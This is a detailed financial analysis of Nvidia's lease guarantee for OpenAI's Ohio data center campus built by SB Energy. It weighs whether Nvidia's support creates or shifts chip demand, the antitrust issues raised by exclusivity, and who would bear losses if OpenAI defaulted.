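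The change probably began before Kress took over. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had already started to pull back and that Kress was likely to go further. *Interim Nvidia CEO Colette Kress Has Tried to Tame Nvidia’s Riskiest Bets* (The Information, 2026) describes her as a restraining influence as chief financial officer. Huang's departure was officially unrelated to this change. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) quotes the board's chair, Harvey Jones, as attributing it to personal behavior that broke the company's code of conduct.

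Asking for proof of customers answers the complaint about borrowed credit better than anything Nvidia offered in August, because it tests demand before Nvidia lends its credit. An AI cloud can meet the requirement with signed contracts. It is less clear what would count for OpenAI, since many of its users pay by the month and can cancel at any time, while the Ohio leases run for 20 years.

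## Would OpenAI's demand for Nvidia chips exist without Nvidia's support?

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have bought without Nvidia's support. That support could have any of three effects, each of which would leave different evidence. It could lead to purchases that OpenAI would never have made, bring forward purchases that OpenAI would have made later, once its credit had improved, or ensure that OpenAI chose Nvidia's chips over a competitor's for computing it needed anyway.

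| Effect of the support | What OpenAI would otherwise have done | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Creates purchases | Bought fewer AI chips from anyone | Idle chips, a buyer whose customers cannot cover the cost, orders that fall when support ends |
| Brings purchases forward | Bought the same chips some years later | Full use of existing chips, lenders waiting for a better credit rating, a gap in later orders |
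| Wins purchases from rivals | Bought some of the chips from AMD, Broadcom or others | Competing orders, other bidders for the site, terms that keep other chips out |

Critics who call demand artificial usually mean that the purchases would not happen without Nvidia's support. Support that only moved purchases earlier could also hurt chip factories and power companies, because sales would drop later. If the support only shifted orders from AMD to Nvidia, the demand would be real and the harm would fall on Nvidia's competitors.

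### Nvidia has more orders than chips

Nvidia's best evidence for real demand is that it can't make enough chips. On Nvidia's November call, Kress raised her growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, citing stronger demand from end users and more help from suppliers. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). That would bring fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion, and 75 percent growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. Customers' forecasts had implied that revenue would double, to roughly $850 billion on the same base.

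Forecasts are weak evidence by themselves, because buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need. The internet equipment maker Cisco stocked up to meet such orders in 2000 and wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory the following year. Nvidia has at least backed its forecasts with its own money. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, including $390 billion for supply. Nvidia would lose heavily on those contracts if the orders disappeared, so it evidently believes its customers, though it could still be wrong.

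Rental prices are better evidence because customers are paying them now. Kress said in November that the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, had risen more than 60 percent since its launch, and that cloud companies were using all the Nvidia computing they had. Rents for older generations were rising too, even though the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for, had fallen almost 60 percent since May. AI companies were paying more for the machines while charging less for each unit of output, which suggests that use was growing very quickly and that large numbers of chips were not sitting idle.

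Sales to the largest cloud companies, which don't need Nvidia's credit, are also growing. They rose 13 percent to $49 billion in the quarter to July, and another 23 percent to $60 billion in the quarter to October. Kress said on Nvidia's August call that Amazon is installing 2 million more Nvidia graphics processors between August 2026 and mid-2028. That is a third more than one generation of processors at the Ohio site. Kerravala reported that the big cloud companies got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time the previous system took, so they seem to be using the chips they buy.

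However, this growth partly depends on OpenAI, because the cloud companies buy many of their chips to rent to AI labs. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog of signed contracts. Kress cited an industry backlog of $2.5 trillion as a sign of strong demand, but some of that money will have to come from OpenAI, whose ability to pay is in dispute.

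Investors also pay for much of the computing. Kress said in August that AI startups had raised more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent about 70 percent of such funding on computing. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in almost the same six months. Even if all of that had gone to those startups, it would have been only about a tenth of what they raised. Most of the demand that investors fund therefore doesn't depend on Nvidia's cash, though it does depend on investors remaining willing to fund losses.

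During the shortage, Nvidia sells every chip it can make, so helping one customer cannot add much to its total sales, but it can change who gets the chips. Kress said in November that Nvidia charges customers uniform prices and allocates supply according to whether they have a site ready and the money in place. A lab with a guaranteed lease is more likely to meet both conditions, so Nvidia's credit could move OpenAI ahead of a buyer that would have taken the same chips without help.

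The chip shortage may have ended by the time OpenAI fills the Ohio site. Nvidia has supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, so it is preparing to make far more chips by then. If production catches up with demand, an order that exists only because of Nvidia's credit would add to Nvidia's sales.

### The labs that supply a quarter of next year's business

Kress expected a quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 business to come from labs relying on Nvidia's balance sheet. Based on the November forecast, that would be about $185 billion.

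Kress was apparently counting everything these labs would use, including computing they could get on their own, so a quarter of Nvidia's sales would not necessarily vanish without its support. The unnamed second lab, for example, had already secured substantial Nvidia capacity on its own. The Ohio guarantee can account for almost none of the $185 billion, because of when the buildings open. The remainder would have to come from Nvidia's other support, such as its share purchases and the financing platforms.

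The leading labs account for a larger share of Nvidia's growth than of its sales. Their 15 percent of this year's data center revenue is nearly $60 billion. If Kress meant the same labs in both forecasts, their purchases would triple in a year, while Nvidia's other sales would grow by about half. The labs would then account for about 40 percent of Nvidia's growth in fiscal 2028.

The labs' purchases also affect the shortage. If demand is on course for $850 billion and supply for $740 billion, $110 billion of orders would go unfilled. The labs could close that gap by cutting their $185 billion of purchases by about 60 percent. The shortage is good evidence that Nvidia doesn't need to create demand for its chips today, but it might not last if the labs lost their funding.

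### The $600 billion estimate

Nvidia's $600 billion estimate appears to cover 16 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI, judging by Nvidia's revenue range for the Ohio site. Nvidia called 12 of those gigawatts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments", and the other 4 depend on Nvidia extending its support to the rest of the campus.

Nvidia earns $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, so 12 gigawatts would be worth $480 billion and 16 would be worth $640 billion. The $600 billion figure corresponds to 15 gigawatts, which is closer to 16 than to 12. Some of OpenAI's chips are also older and cheaper, which would lower the total. If 2.7 of the 16 gigawatts were Blackwell systems at $25 billion per gigawatt and the rest were Vera Rubin, the total would be almost exactly $600 billion.

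If the estimate assumes 16 gigawatts, it includes about $150 billion of chips for the second half of the Ohio campus. Nvidia has not guaranteed any leases there and does not have to. Nvidia also has not said how much of the planned 12 gigawatts OpenAI has ordered under a binding contract.

The estimate also contains some evidence in Nvidia's favour. The 12 gigawatts appear to include the first 4.25 in Ohio, which leaves 7.75, nearly two-thirds of the total, at other sites. OpenAI was therefore planning to use a great deal of Nvidia equipment without this guarantee. But at many of its other sites, a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle buys the equipment and rents it to OpenAI, so OpenAI relies on that company's credit much as it relies on Nvidia's in Ohio.

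### Whether OpenAI's customers can pay for it

A company can want more computing than it can afford. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing". Many news outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but Axios later reported that that figure counted sales through partners in full.

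Two flat months are too few to show that growth has ended. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. It has many real customers, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

Investors cover OpenAI's losses. At $10.9 billion a quarter, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its 2026 funding round would pay for a little under three years of losses, and Nvidia's $30 billion share would pay for about eight months. Unless OpenAI had cut its losses, it would need more capital once the $122 billion was spent, at about the time the first Ohio rent fell due. Curry (2026), in *Nvidia, SB Energy Announce Massive Ohio Data Center for OpenAI*, reported in August that the company planned to go public within a year, which would be one way to raise that capital.

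The published terms don't include the Ohio rent, but the $105 billion cap allows a rough estimate for the first 4.25 IT-GW. If the cap is the total of 20 years of payments, OpenAI would pay about $5 billion a year. If it is the cost of the site, and SB Energy recovers that cost over 20 years with 7 percent interest, OpenAI would pay about $10 billion a year. The actual payments could be higher, since Nvidia has guaranteed only some of the lease and power costs.

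The chips would cost much more than the rent. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the first generation comes to $170 billion, or $34 billion a year before interest if OpenAI pays over five years. Rent and chips together would cost roughly $39 billion to $44 billion a year, most of what OpenAI now earns. Nvidia's guarantee therefore covers the building, which is the cheaper part of the project, but someone still has to finance the chips inside it.

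OpenAI will not face the full bill until about 2030, so its growth matters more than its present revenue. If revenue grew 30 percent a year from $50 billion, it would reach about $143 billion by the end of 2030, and the first half of the Ohio site would take between a quarter and a third of it. OpenAI might be able to afford that if Ohio were its only large site, but Curry put the company's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion for about 30 gigawatts. If all of that cost as much to run as Ohio, OpenAI would owe about $280 billion to $310 billion a year. It could afford that if its revenue doubled every year, but not at 30 percent growth.

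Hong noted that Nvidia, in its own investor materials, expects OpenAI to pay for the buildout by reinvesting future revenue, so Nvidia is also relying on customers that OpenAI doesn't have yet. This is normal for a fast-growing company, but it means that today's full data centers don't prove OpenAI will be able to pay for the Ohio deal.

Curry reported that OpenAI ended some European projects of Stargate, its data center program, and withdrew from other planned sites while adding hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments in the United States. A shortage of money would explain the withdrawals, but so would a preference for larger sites with more power. Either way, OpenAI's announced capacity is a poor guide to what it will build. If Ohio replaces some of the canceled sites, part of the Ohio order replaces chips that OpenAI would have installed elsewhere.

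Demand for AI could hold up even if OpenAI faltered. Kress said in November that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October. Anthropic counts partners' sales in full, so the most comparable OpenAI figure is the $70 billion. If customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing power. But Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon, so Nvidia could not assume that it would get the same orders.

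### What an exclusive site takes from other chipmakers

OpenAI has agreed to use a lot of equipment from Nvidia's competitors. Its October 2025 agreement with AMD covers 6 gigawatts of graphics processors. That month it also announced a plan with Broadcom to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. In early 2026 it added about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and 750 megawatts from Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI processors. Such plans can shrink, as Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent did.

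Together with Nvidia's 12 gigawatts, these plans total almost 31 gigawatts, close to the figure Curry reported. Nvidia would supply about 39 percent of that. Curry puts Nvidia's share of the overall AI chip market at more than 85 percent, so OpenAI is one of the customers Nvidia has most reason to worry about losing. AMD has also given OpenAI a strong reason to complete its purchases, because OpenAI receives AMD's warrants only as it installs AMD chips.

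On these numbers, AMD and Broadcom need not lose any business if other chips are kept out of the first half of the Ohio campus. OpenAI could put Nvidia's equipment in Ohio and theirs elsewhere. If it builds about 30 gigawatts and Nvidia supplies 12, 18 would be left for other suppliers, almost as much as they have been promised. If Nvidia's share grew to 16, only 14 would be left, and OpenAI would not have room for some of their planned chips.

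The exclusivity would matter much more if OpenAI built less than it has announced, which is likely given its finances. If OpenAI has to cut back, it will probably cancel projects without a site before it abandons a building with a 20-year lease. The Ohio site can take only Nvidia's equipment, so most of the cuts could fall on competitors. AMD also cannot sell chips to OpenAI unless OpenAI has a site with enough power to run them, and such sites are scarce.

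The amount of sales that exclusivity might divert to Nvidia depends on which chips OpenAI would otherwise have put in the first 4.25 gigawatts. If Nvidia would have won 85 percent of that capacity, its usual share of the market, exclusivity would add roughly $26 billion to its sales of the first generation of chips. If it would have won only 39 percent, its share of OpenAI's plans, exclusivity would add roughly $104 billion. Exclusivity would add nothing if OpenAI simply moved the other suppliers' chips to different sites.

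Nvidia might have filled most of the site on merit. Curry wrote that companies with their own chips still often install them alongside Nvidia's, and cited SpaceX's decision to build entirely on Nvidia hardware as a recent example. OpenAI has also adopted Nvidia's new Vera central processor, although the published Ohio terms don't require it to use Vera at other sites. But OpenAI's Jalapeño chip shows that the company is trying to rely less on Nvidia for at least some work, and its own chips could improve a great deal over 20 years.

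Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also showed interest in the campus. At least Microsoft and Google needed no guarantor, so the site would probably have found a tenant without Nvidia. Google would very likely have installed many of its own TPUs, and Microsoft and Anthropic use several kinds of chip. Nvidia's guarantee may have had more effect on whose chips the Pike County data center would use than on whether it would be built.

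Lawyers had raised competition concerns about Nvidia and OpenAI well before the Ohio deal. After the two companies announced a letter of intent in September 2025, the antitrust lawyer Andre Barlow told Reuters that their partnership could make it harder for chipmakers such as AMD to grow. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, worried that Nvidia would have an incentive to give OpenAI's competitors worse terms. Nvidia replied that every customer would remain a top priority, whether or not it owned shares in them. Nvidia's policy of uniform prices addresses Allensworth's concern about terms, but it allocates chips to buyers with funded sites, which still favours those whose sites it has helped to fund.

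Exclusive contracts are usually legal in the United States unless they shut competitors out of a substantial part of a market. In the leading case, *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a utility's 20-year contract to buy all the coal for a new power plant from one company, because the contract covered less than 1 percent of the relevant coal market. At next year's pace, Nvidia alone would sell enough chips for about 55 gigawatts in three years. The first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio would be about 8 percent of that, well below the 30 or 40 percent at which courts tend to become concerned.

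Nvidia faces more legal risk than the coal company, because courts are stricter with a dominant seller and may consider the combined effect of similar contracts. Nvidia could argue that exclusivity is a fair exchange for the risk it takes on the lease. That defence would weaken if the exclusivity outlasted the guarantee, as a literal reading of the template allows, or if Nvidia signed many more sites on the same terms.

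### What the support probably changed

The evidence best supports the conclusion that Nvidia's support brought OpenAI's purchases forward. OpenAI was short of computing capacity, and SB Energy agreed to the lease only with Nvidia's guarantee. The guarantee ends if OpenAI's credit becomes good enough, so the companies evidently thought OpenAI might eventually be able to support such a lease alone. Without Nvidia's support, OpenAI would probably have waited, rented more from cloud companies or taken a smaller site. We don't know how long it would have waited, and another tenant might well have taken the Pike County site in the meantime.

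Nvidia also probably won some business from its competitors, since the contract excludes their chips and OpenAI had planned to buy them. The amount could be close to zero if OpenAI builds everything it has announced, or approach $100 billion per generation if OpenAI cuts back but keeps the Ohio project.

The case that Nvidia created the demand for its chips is weak for the market as a whole, at least until early 2028, because other customers are waiting for them. It is stronger for OpenAI, which could not pay for the Ohio campus from its present revenue. If OpenAI's sales stall and lenders keep funding the buildings because of Nvidia's support, Nvidia will have created some of OpenAI's orders. The second half of the campus is a fairly clean test, because Nvidia has not yet promised to support it. If lenders finance those 3.75 IT-GW on OpenAI's credit alone, that would be good evidence that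 OpenAI's demand can exist without Nvidia's support.

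## Who would lose money if OpenAI stopped paying rent?

Who would lose money depends on when OpenAI stopped paying. As of December 2026, the backers have put fairly little money into the Ohio campus, and no lease there has begun. From 2028, lenders will have tens of billions of dollars in the buildings, and Nvidia's guarantees will start to take effect.

### How SB Energy plans to pay for the campus

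The best guide to the cost is SB Energy's filing for a stock market listing, updated on 19 November. The company plans to spend $176 billion over about six years, including $173 billion on data centers, according to Quartr's summary of the filing, *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). It has contracts for 8.8 IT-GW, nearly all with OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, which works out to about $20 billion per IT-GW. At that rate, the 4.25 IT-GW that Nvidia has guaranteed would cost about $84 billion and the whole Ohio campus about $158 billion, not counting chips.

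SB Energy has very little of that money. Axios called its bet on solving OpenAI's power problem "a precarious perch". At the end of September, SB Energy had $1 billion of unrestricted cash and $4.6 billion of debt. It took in $177 million in the first nine months of the year, nearly all from its power business, and had no data center in operation. According to Latitude Media, it turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and runs data centers.

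SB Energy hopes to raise some of the money by selling shares to the public. Latitude Media reported a target of $5 billion to $7 billion. SB Energy has since considered waiting until December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

Nvidia's investment also depends on the listing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Route 23, Ohio* that Nvidia has already paid $1.5 billion for shares at 90 percent of the eventual listing price. Nvidia has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares at the full price, but that agreement lapses if the purchase has not closed by 15 May 2027. The $3 billion total matches the upper figure journalists reported just before the signing. The discount makes it unlikely that Nvidia overpaid for its shares to help the project, unless public investors overpay too.

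A $7 billion listing and Nvidia's $3 billion would bring in $10 billion. If lenders covered 80 percent of the cost, the owners would need about $17 billion for the guaranteed 4.25 IT-GW, or about $32 billion for the whole campus. SoftBank is the obvious source for the rest.

SB Energy has never borrowed nearly this much. Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised the company, described a $999 million bond issue in May as its largest project financing to date. The bonds paid for a data center in Austin, Texas, with 50 megawatts of computing capacity, which also works out at $20 billion per IT-GW. A single phase in Ohio has more than nine times that capacity. Milbank described the Austin tenant as high-quality, yet the bonds were high-yield, meaning below investment grade. SB Energy's chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said Nvidia's participation could help the company get investment-grade financing,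 according to Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO*.

The power plants need separate funding, and SiliconANGLE put their cost at $33 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a SoftBank affiliate is to operate about 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants for a company jointly owned by the US Department of Commerce and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender. US officials have said that Japan is funding the plants, but SB Energy wrote in its filing that the money should come from commitments "subject to political and budgetary processes". SB Energy has no agreement with either government.

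If the gas plants came late, SB Energy could open only the early buildings, which can run mostly on existing lines. OpenAI's leases let it leave if SB Energy misses certain milestones, so OpenAI might do so without defaulting. In that case Nvidia would probably owe nothing, and SB Energy and its lenders would be left with unfinished buildings.

### What SB Energy has built and raised since August

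SB Energy has cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings but had laid no foundations by 10 November, judging by satellite images that Cape Fear Advisors examined. In its filing, SB Energy lists all 8 IT-GW in Ohio as contracted but not under construction.

The permits are at an early stage too. In October, *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) described state environmental applications for six data center buildings and a large gas plant. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to Ohio's power siting board for a 1.77-gigawatt plant at the site, and the board has scheduled hearings for 10 December and 6 January. In mid-November, the company's plan for another 5 gigawatts was still at the pre-application stage, and nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline. The utility AEP is further along with its high-voltage line and has a settlement for it before state regulators.

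Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that Pike County's commissioners approved the non-binding term sheet on 18 November, hours after the final draft was ready. If a final agreement keeps those terms, SB Energy will owe the county and its schools $120 million by September 2029, whether or not any building is operating.

SoftBank has meanwhile reduced its exposure to the power business, taking a $3.7 billion charge on 10 November to withdraw from reservations for power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy told investors it had access to enough turbines to meet its schedule. That could still be true if SoftBank gave up equipment meant for other projects.

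Nvidia's $1.5 billion is the only large new sum SB Energy is known to have received since the August signing. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). No payment was expected in Ohio, because no lease had begun there. If OpenAI failed in the next few months, the backers would probably lose a few billion dollars on the campus itself.

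### How a default would spread

Suppose instead that all nine guaranteed phases have been open for five years when OpenAI runs out of money. SB Energy's $439 billion backlog, most of which is data center leases, gives an idea of the rent. If all of it covered 8.8 IT-GW for 20 years, the guaranteed phases would bring in about $10.6 billion a year, close to the higher of the two rents estimated earlier from Nvidia's cap. The examples below use $10 billion a year.

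OpenAI would probably file for bankruptcy protection and keep operating, because its models and customers would be worth more in a working business. US law would give it up to 210 days to choose which leases to keep, or longer if the landlord agreed. It would owe rent on the Ohio buildings during that time, and SB Energy could not end the leases without the court's permission. If OpenAI needed the Ohio computers to serve its customers, it might keep those leases and give up other sites. It could also ask for a lower rent, but Nvidia would have to consent to the reduction.

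If OpenAI gave up the Ohio leases, SB Energy would lose its income but would still have to pay its lenders and power suppliers. It would owe about $5.9 billion a year on a debt of $67 billion (80 percent of the estimated cost) at 6 percent over 20 years. It could draw on OpenAI's security deposit and the debt reserve, and Nvidia would pay some of the costs while deciding what to do with the site.

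Lenders to a project usually have first claim on its income and property, but not on the parent company's other assets. In this example, SB Energy would have paid the debt down to about $57 billion after five years. Nvidia's guaranteed minimum would then be about $79 billion, assuming it falls evenly over the 20 years. So lenders should get all their money back on the open buildings, provided Nvidia pays and they are paid before the power suppliers. Their risk is greater while a building is under construction, and greater still on the second half of the campus, which Nvidia has not guaranteed.

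The people who paid for the chips could lose more than those who paid for the buildings. One generation of equipment for the guaranteed phases would cost about $170 billion, twice as much as the buildings, and Nvidia's published guarantee does not cover it. If OpenAI failed soon after the chips arrived, their owners or lenders would have to find another user quickly, because newer processors would reduce the chips' value.

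SoftBank would lose money on both SB Energy and OpenAI. As SB Energy's owner, it gets paid after the lenders. It also has a large stake in OpenAI, and shareholders of an insolvent company usually get little or nothing. Lenders might press SoftBank to put more money into SB Energy, which already relies on its parent. SB Energy told investors it could stay in business for the next year partly because its parent has guaranteed the completion of another project.

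OpenAI itself would lose money on its holdings in SB Energy. It bought shares in January and also has warrants, which SB Energy valued at $3.6 billion when it issued them for the Texas lease and at $5.5 billion in June, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. These holdings give OpenAI a reason to keep paying rent while it can, but they would fall in value just when OpenAI most needed to sell them.

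Public bodies would also lose money. Pike County expects about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation. Each phase is almost certainly one building, because nine phases totaling 4.25 IT-GW and seventeen buildings totaling 8 IT-GW both average about 0.47 IT-GW. If all nine buildings stood empty, the county, its schools and other local bodies would lose about $49 million a year. If the US and Japanese governments finance the gas plants, their joint company would lose its main customer. But Nvidia's guarantee would cover part of the power bill, and the plants could sell electricity to the grid.

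### Could SB Energy find another tenant?

In 2026 SB Energy could probably find another tenant. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all wanted the site in July, and computing is so scarce that rents for old chips are rising. Elon Musk, whose companies run large data centers, wrote in November that rents for "large, coherent blocks of compute" were rising while rents for small amounts were falling, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If he is right, a campus of this size has an advantage over most AI cloud sites. SB Energy could also lease the nine buildings separately, so it would not need a single tenant for all 4.25 gigawatts.

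The exclusivity clause could put off a tenant such as Google. Nvidia could waive the clause, and would have good reason to if it would otherwise have to pay several billion dollars. But then it would be helping to fill the campus with a competitor's chips.

A replacement tenant without an investment-grade rating would bring back the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. Companies with the strongest credit can usually find their own sites, and would bargain hard over a half-empty campus.

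Ownership of the land may cause delays. In April, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) placed the data center on leased land at the federal site. SB Energy's notice to the federal Permitting Council placed the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the site. If some of the guaranteed buildings stand on federal land, the department may have a say in a new tenant or a sale.

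Finding new tenants quickly matters almost as much as the rent they pay. The table shows the rent they would have to pay for Nvidia to owe nothing, assuming a guaranteed minimum of $79 billion and 15 years left on the leases. It discounts future rent to its present value at 7 percent a year.

| Time the buildings stand empty | Rent needed, compared with OpenAI's |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| One year | 96% |
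| Two years | 108% |

On these assumptions, Nvidia would owe money after two years without a tenant, even if the new tenants paid as much as OpenAI had. The actual thresholds depend on the discount rate and the schedule of minimums, neither of which Nvidia has disclosed.

### OpenAI failing alone, and a general fall in demand

OpenAI could fail while the rest of the industry did well, perhaps because customers had moved to Anthropic or Google. Suppose that a year later, new tenants took over the nine buildings at 90 percent of the old rent. Their leases would be worth about $74 billion, and Nvidia would pay SB Energy the remaining $5 billion of the guaranteed minimum. Nvidia might even sell more chips, since the new tenants would probably want newer equipment.

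If demand fell across the market, SB Energy would compete for tenants with every other landlord that had an empty data center. If the buildings stood empty for three years and then brought in 30 percent of the old rent, the new leases would be worth about $19 billion, so Nvidia would pay about $59 billion.

The table adds Nvidia's other losses if OpenAI fails alone and in a general slump. Both cases assume that Nvidia loses the full $30 billion it paid for OpenAI's shares. They also assume that Nvidia buys $3 billion of SB Energy's shares, which lose a quarter of their value if OpenAI fails alone and all of it in a slump. The slump case also assumes that Nvidia's data center sales run a third below their latest pace for one year.

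| Illustrative losses | OpenAI fails alone | AI demand falls generally |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's payment to SB Energy | $5 billion | $59 billion |
| Nvidia's OpenAI shares | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Nvidia's SB Energy shares | $0.8 billion | $3 billion |
| Nvidia's lost gross profit on chips | None | $107 billion |
| **Nvidia's total** | **$36 billion** | **$199 billion** |
| SB Energy's loss on the guaranteed leases | $12 billion | $12 billion |
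| Lenders' loss on the guaranteed buildings | None | None |

SB Energy loses about $12 billion on these leases in both cases, because OpenAI's remaining rent was worth about $91 billion and SB Energy ends up with the guaranteed minimum of $79 billion. Once recoveries fall below that minimum, Nvidia bears any further loss, up to the cap. In effect, Nvidia has insured SB Energy and its lenders against a collapse in the AI property market as well as against OpenAI's failure.

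SB Energy would still do much worse in a slump than the table suggests, because it would have no such protection for the second half of the campus and its Texas site has the same tenant.

In a general slump, the guarantee would account for less than a third of Nvidia's losses. Lost chip sales would cost it more, and Nvidia would suffer most of that loss even if it had never signed the Ohio deal. The deal would add a large bill in the same year. Nvidia would also face claims from AI clouds on its other guarantees and on its promises to rent their spare capacity.

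Nvidia could owe more, depending on when the slump began. If it began in 2030, just after the last phase opened, the guaranteed minimums would total about $100 billion, and Nvidia would owe about $77 billion if new tenants came in on the same terms. By 2045, on the same even schedule, the most it could owe would be about $26 billion.

If OpenAI had a one in four chance of defaulting at the five-year point, and the two cases were equally likely, Nvidia's expected payment would be about $8 billion. That is far below both the cap and the $112 billion or more in gross profit that Nvidia could make from one generation of chips for the site. But the low average would not help Nvidia's shareholders if the large payment came in the year when its profits collapsed.

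### What OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia is worth

OpenAI's promise would be worth the most if the company stopped paying rent while it still had money, for example in a dispute over the quality of the buildings. In most other cases, OpenAI would be insolvent and Nvidia would be one of its many creditors.

If OpenAI failed alone and its unsecured creditors recovered half of what it owed them, Nvidia would get back about $2.6 billion of the $5 billion it had paid. That recovery is plausible if demand for AI is strong, because a competitor might pay a good price for OpenAI's models, staff and customers.

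In a slump, OpenAI's business would sell for much less, and OpenAI would owe money on many other unused leases and computing contracts. Creditors might recover 20 percent of what they were owed, in which case Nvidia would get back about $12 billion on a $59 billion claim, probably after years in court.

US bankruptcy law could reduce even that amount. When a bankrupt tenant gives up a lease, the landlord can claim only one year's rent or 15 percent of the rent for the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. The landlord can also claim any rent left unpaid before the bankruptcy. If 15 years remained at $10 billion a year, SB Energy's claim for future rent would be limited to $22.5 billion. SB Energy could still collect the full shortfall from Nvidia, because the limit does not normally protect a solvent guarantor.

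The limit would probably also apply if Nvidia sought repayment from OpenAI. Courts generally reject a guarantor's claim to the extent that they reject the original creditor's, so Nvidia could have to compete for a share of the same $22.5 billion. If creditors recovered 20 percent, the entire claim would pay $4.5 billion, less than 8 percent of Nvidia's bill. A court might treat OpenAI's promise as a separate debt and allow more. Even so, Nvidia would recover the smallest share of its money in the case where it had paid the most.

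### Whether Nvidia could afford to pay

In November, Nvidia reported quarterly net income of $65.3 billion. The $105 billion cap is about 1.6 times that amount, and the $59 billion payment in the slump example is slightly below it.

Nvidia earned $118 billion in the six months to 26 July, but its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash. The difference came mainly from bills that customers had not yet paid and gains on shares. Nvidia also spent $45.3 billion on dividends and share buybacks in that period. Together with its purchases of other companies' shares, this exceeded its operating cash flow, and it borrowed $24.9 billion. At the end of July it held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities and owed $33.4 billion of debt.

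Much of that spending is optional, including the $28.1 billion Nvidia returned to its shareholders in the October quarter. At that pace, suspending buybacks and dividends for a year would free up $112 billion, enough to pay the whole Ohio guarantee if Nvidia's profits held up. If profits fell by 75%, to about $16 billion a quarter, a $59 billion payment would take nearly all of a year's profit, though Nvidia would almost certainly survive it.

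The guarantee is also only one of many commitments. In July they added up to $530.5 billion, but that total combines very different obligations.

| Commitments in July 2026 | Amount | When Nvidia pays | What Nvidia gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and other purchases | $366 billion | As suppliers deliver | Mostly parts and manufacturing capacity for its products |
| AI cloud agreements and leases to pass on | $56 billion | If customers do not take the capacity or sites | Computing capacity or data centers |
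| Guarantees | $108.5 billion | If a partner defaults | A claim on the partner |

The $366 billion includes $279 billion for supply and manufacturing capacity, which Nvidia expects to pay and then earn back with a profit when it sells the finished chips. It expects to pay little or nothing on the guarantees. Adding the two together mixes planned spending with payments Nvidia would owe only if another party failed to pay.

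The total is more useful for judging a slump, when these obligations would all become a burden at once. If customers canceled orders, Nvidia would have to pay for memory it could not use, rent data centers nobody wanted and cover its partners' defaults. If a quarter of its $390 billion of supply commitments became worthless, Nvidia would lose about $98 billion, more than it would pay in Ohio in the slump example.

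Shilov's November total of $540 billion probably leaves out the guarantees, which had reached $118 billion by then. July's total without guarantees was $422 billion, and growth in supply commitments accounts for nearly all of the increase from that figure to $540 billion. If the November total does leave out the guarantees, the figure comparable to July's $530.5 billion would be about $658 billion, and Ohio's share of the total would have fallen from 20 percent to 16 percent.

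### How investors and rating agencies have judged the risk

Nvidia's shares fell by roughly 4.5 percent during the trading day in July when investors learned of the talks over a $250 billion guarantee. Birmingham estimated the lost market value at about $250 billion, or roughly $10 a share. The expected cost of the guarantee would be that high only if Nvidia were certain to pay the maximum. Some investors may have worried more about what the talks implied for demand, and Nvidia's shares often move by several percent for other reasons.

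The price of insuring Nvidia's debt is a more direct measure. In July, Nvidia's five-year CDS spread rose from 40 to 82 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which raised the annual cost of insuring $10 million of its bonds from $40,000 to $82,000. If bondholders would recover 40 percent after a default, a common assumption, the implied chance of Nvidia defaulting within five years rose from about 3 percent to almost 7 percent. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for their expected losses.

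Even after doubling to 82 basis points, the spread is modest for a company that might have taken on a $250 billion guarantee. It also covers only a small part of the Ohio risk, because a five-year contract bought in July 2026 ends in 2031, shortly after the last guaranteed phase is due to open. The guarantees could run for almost another two decades.

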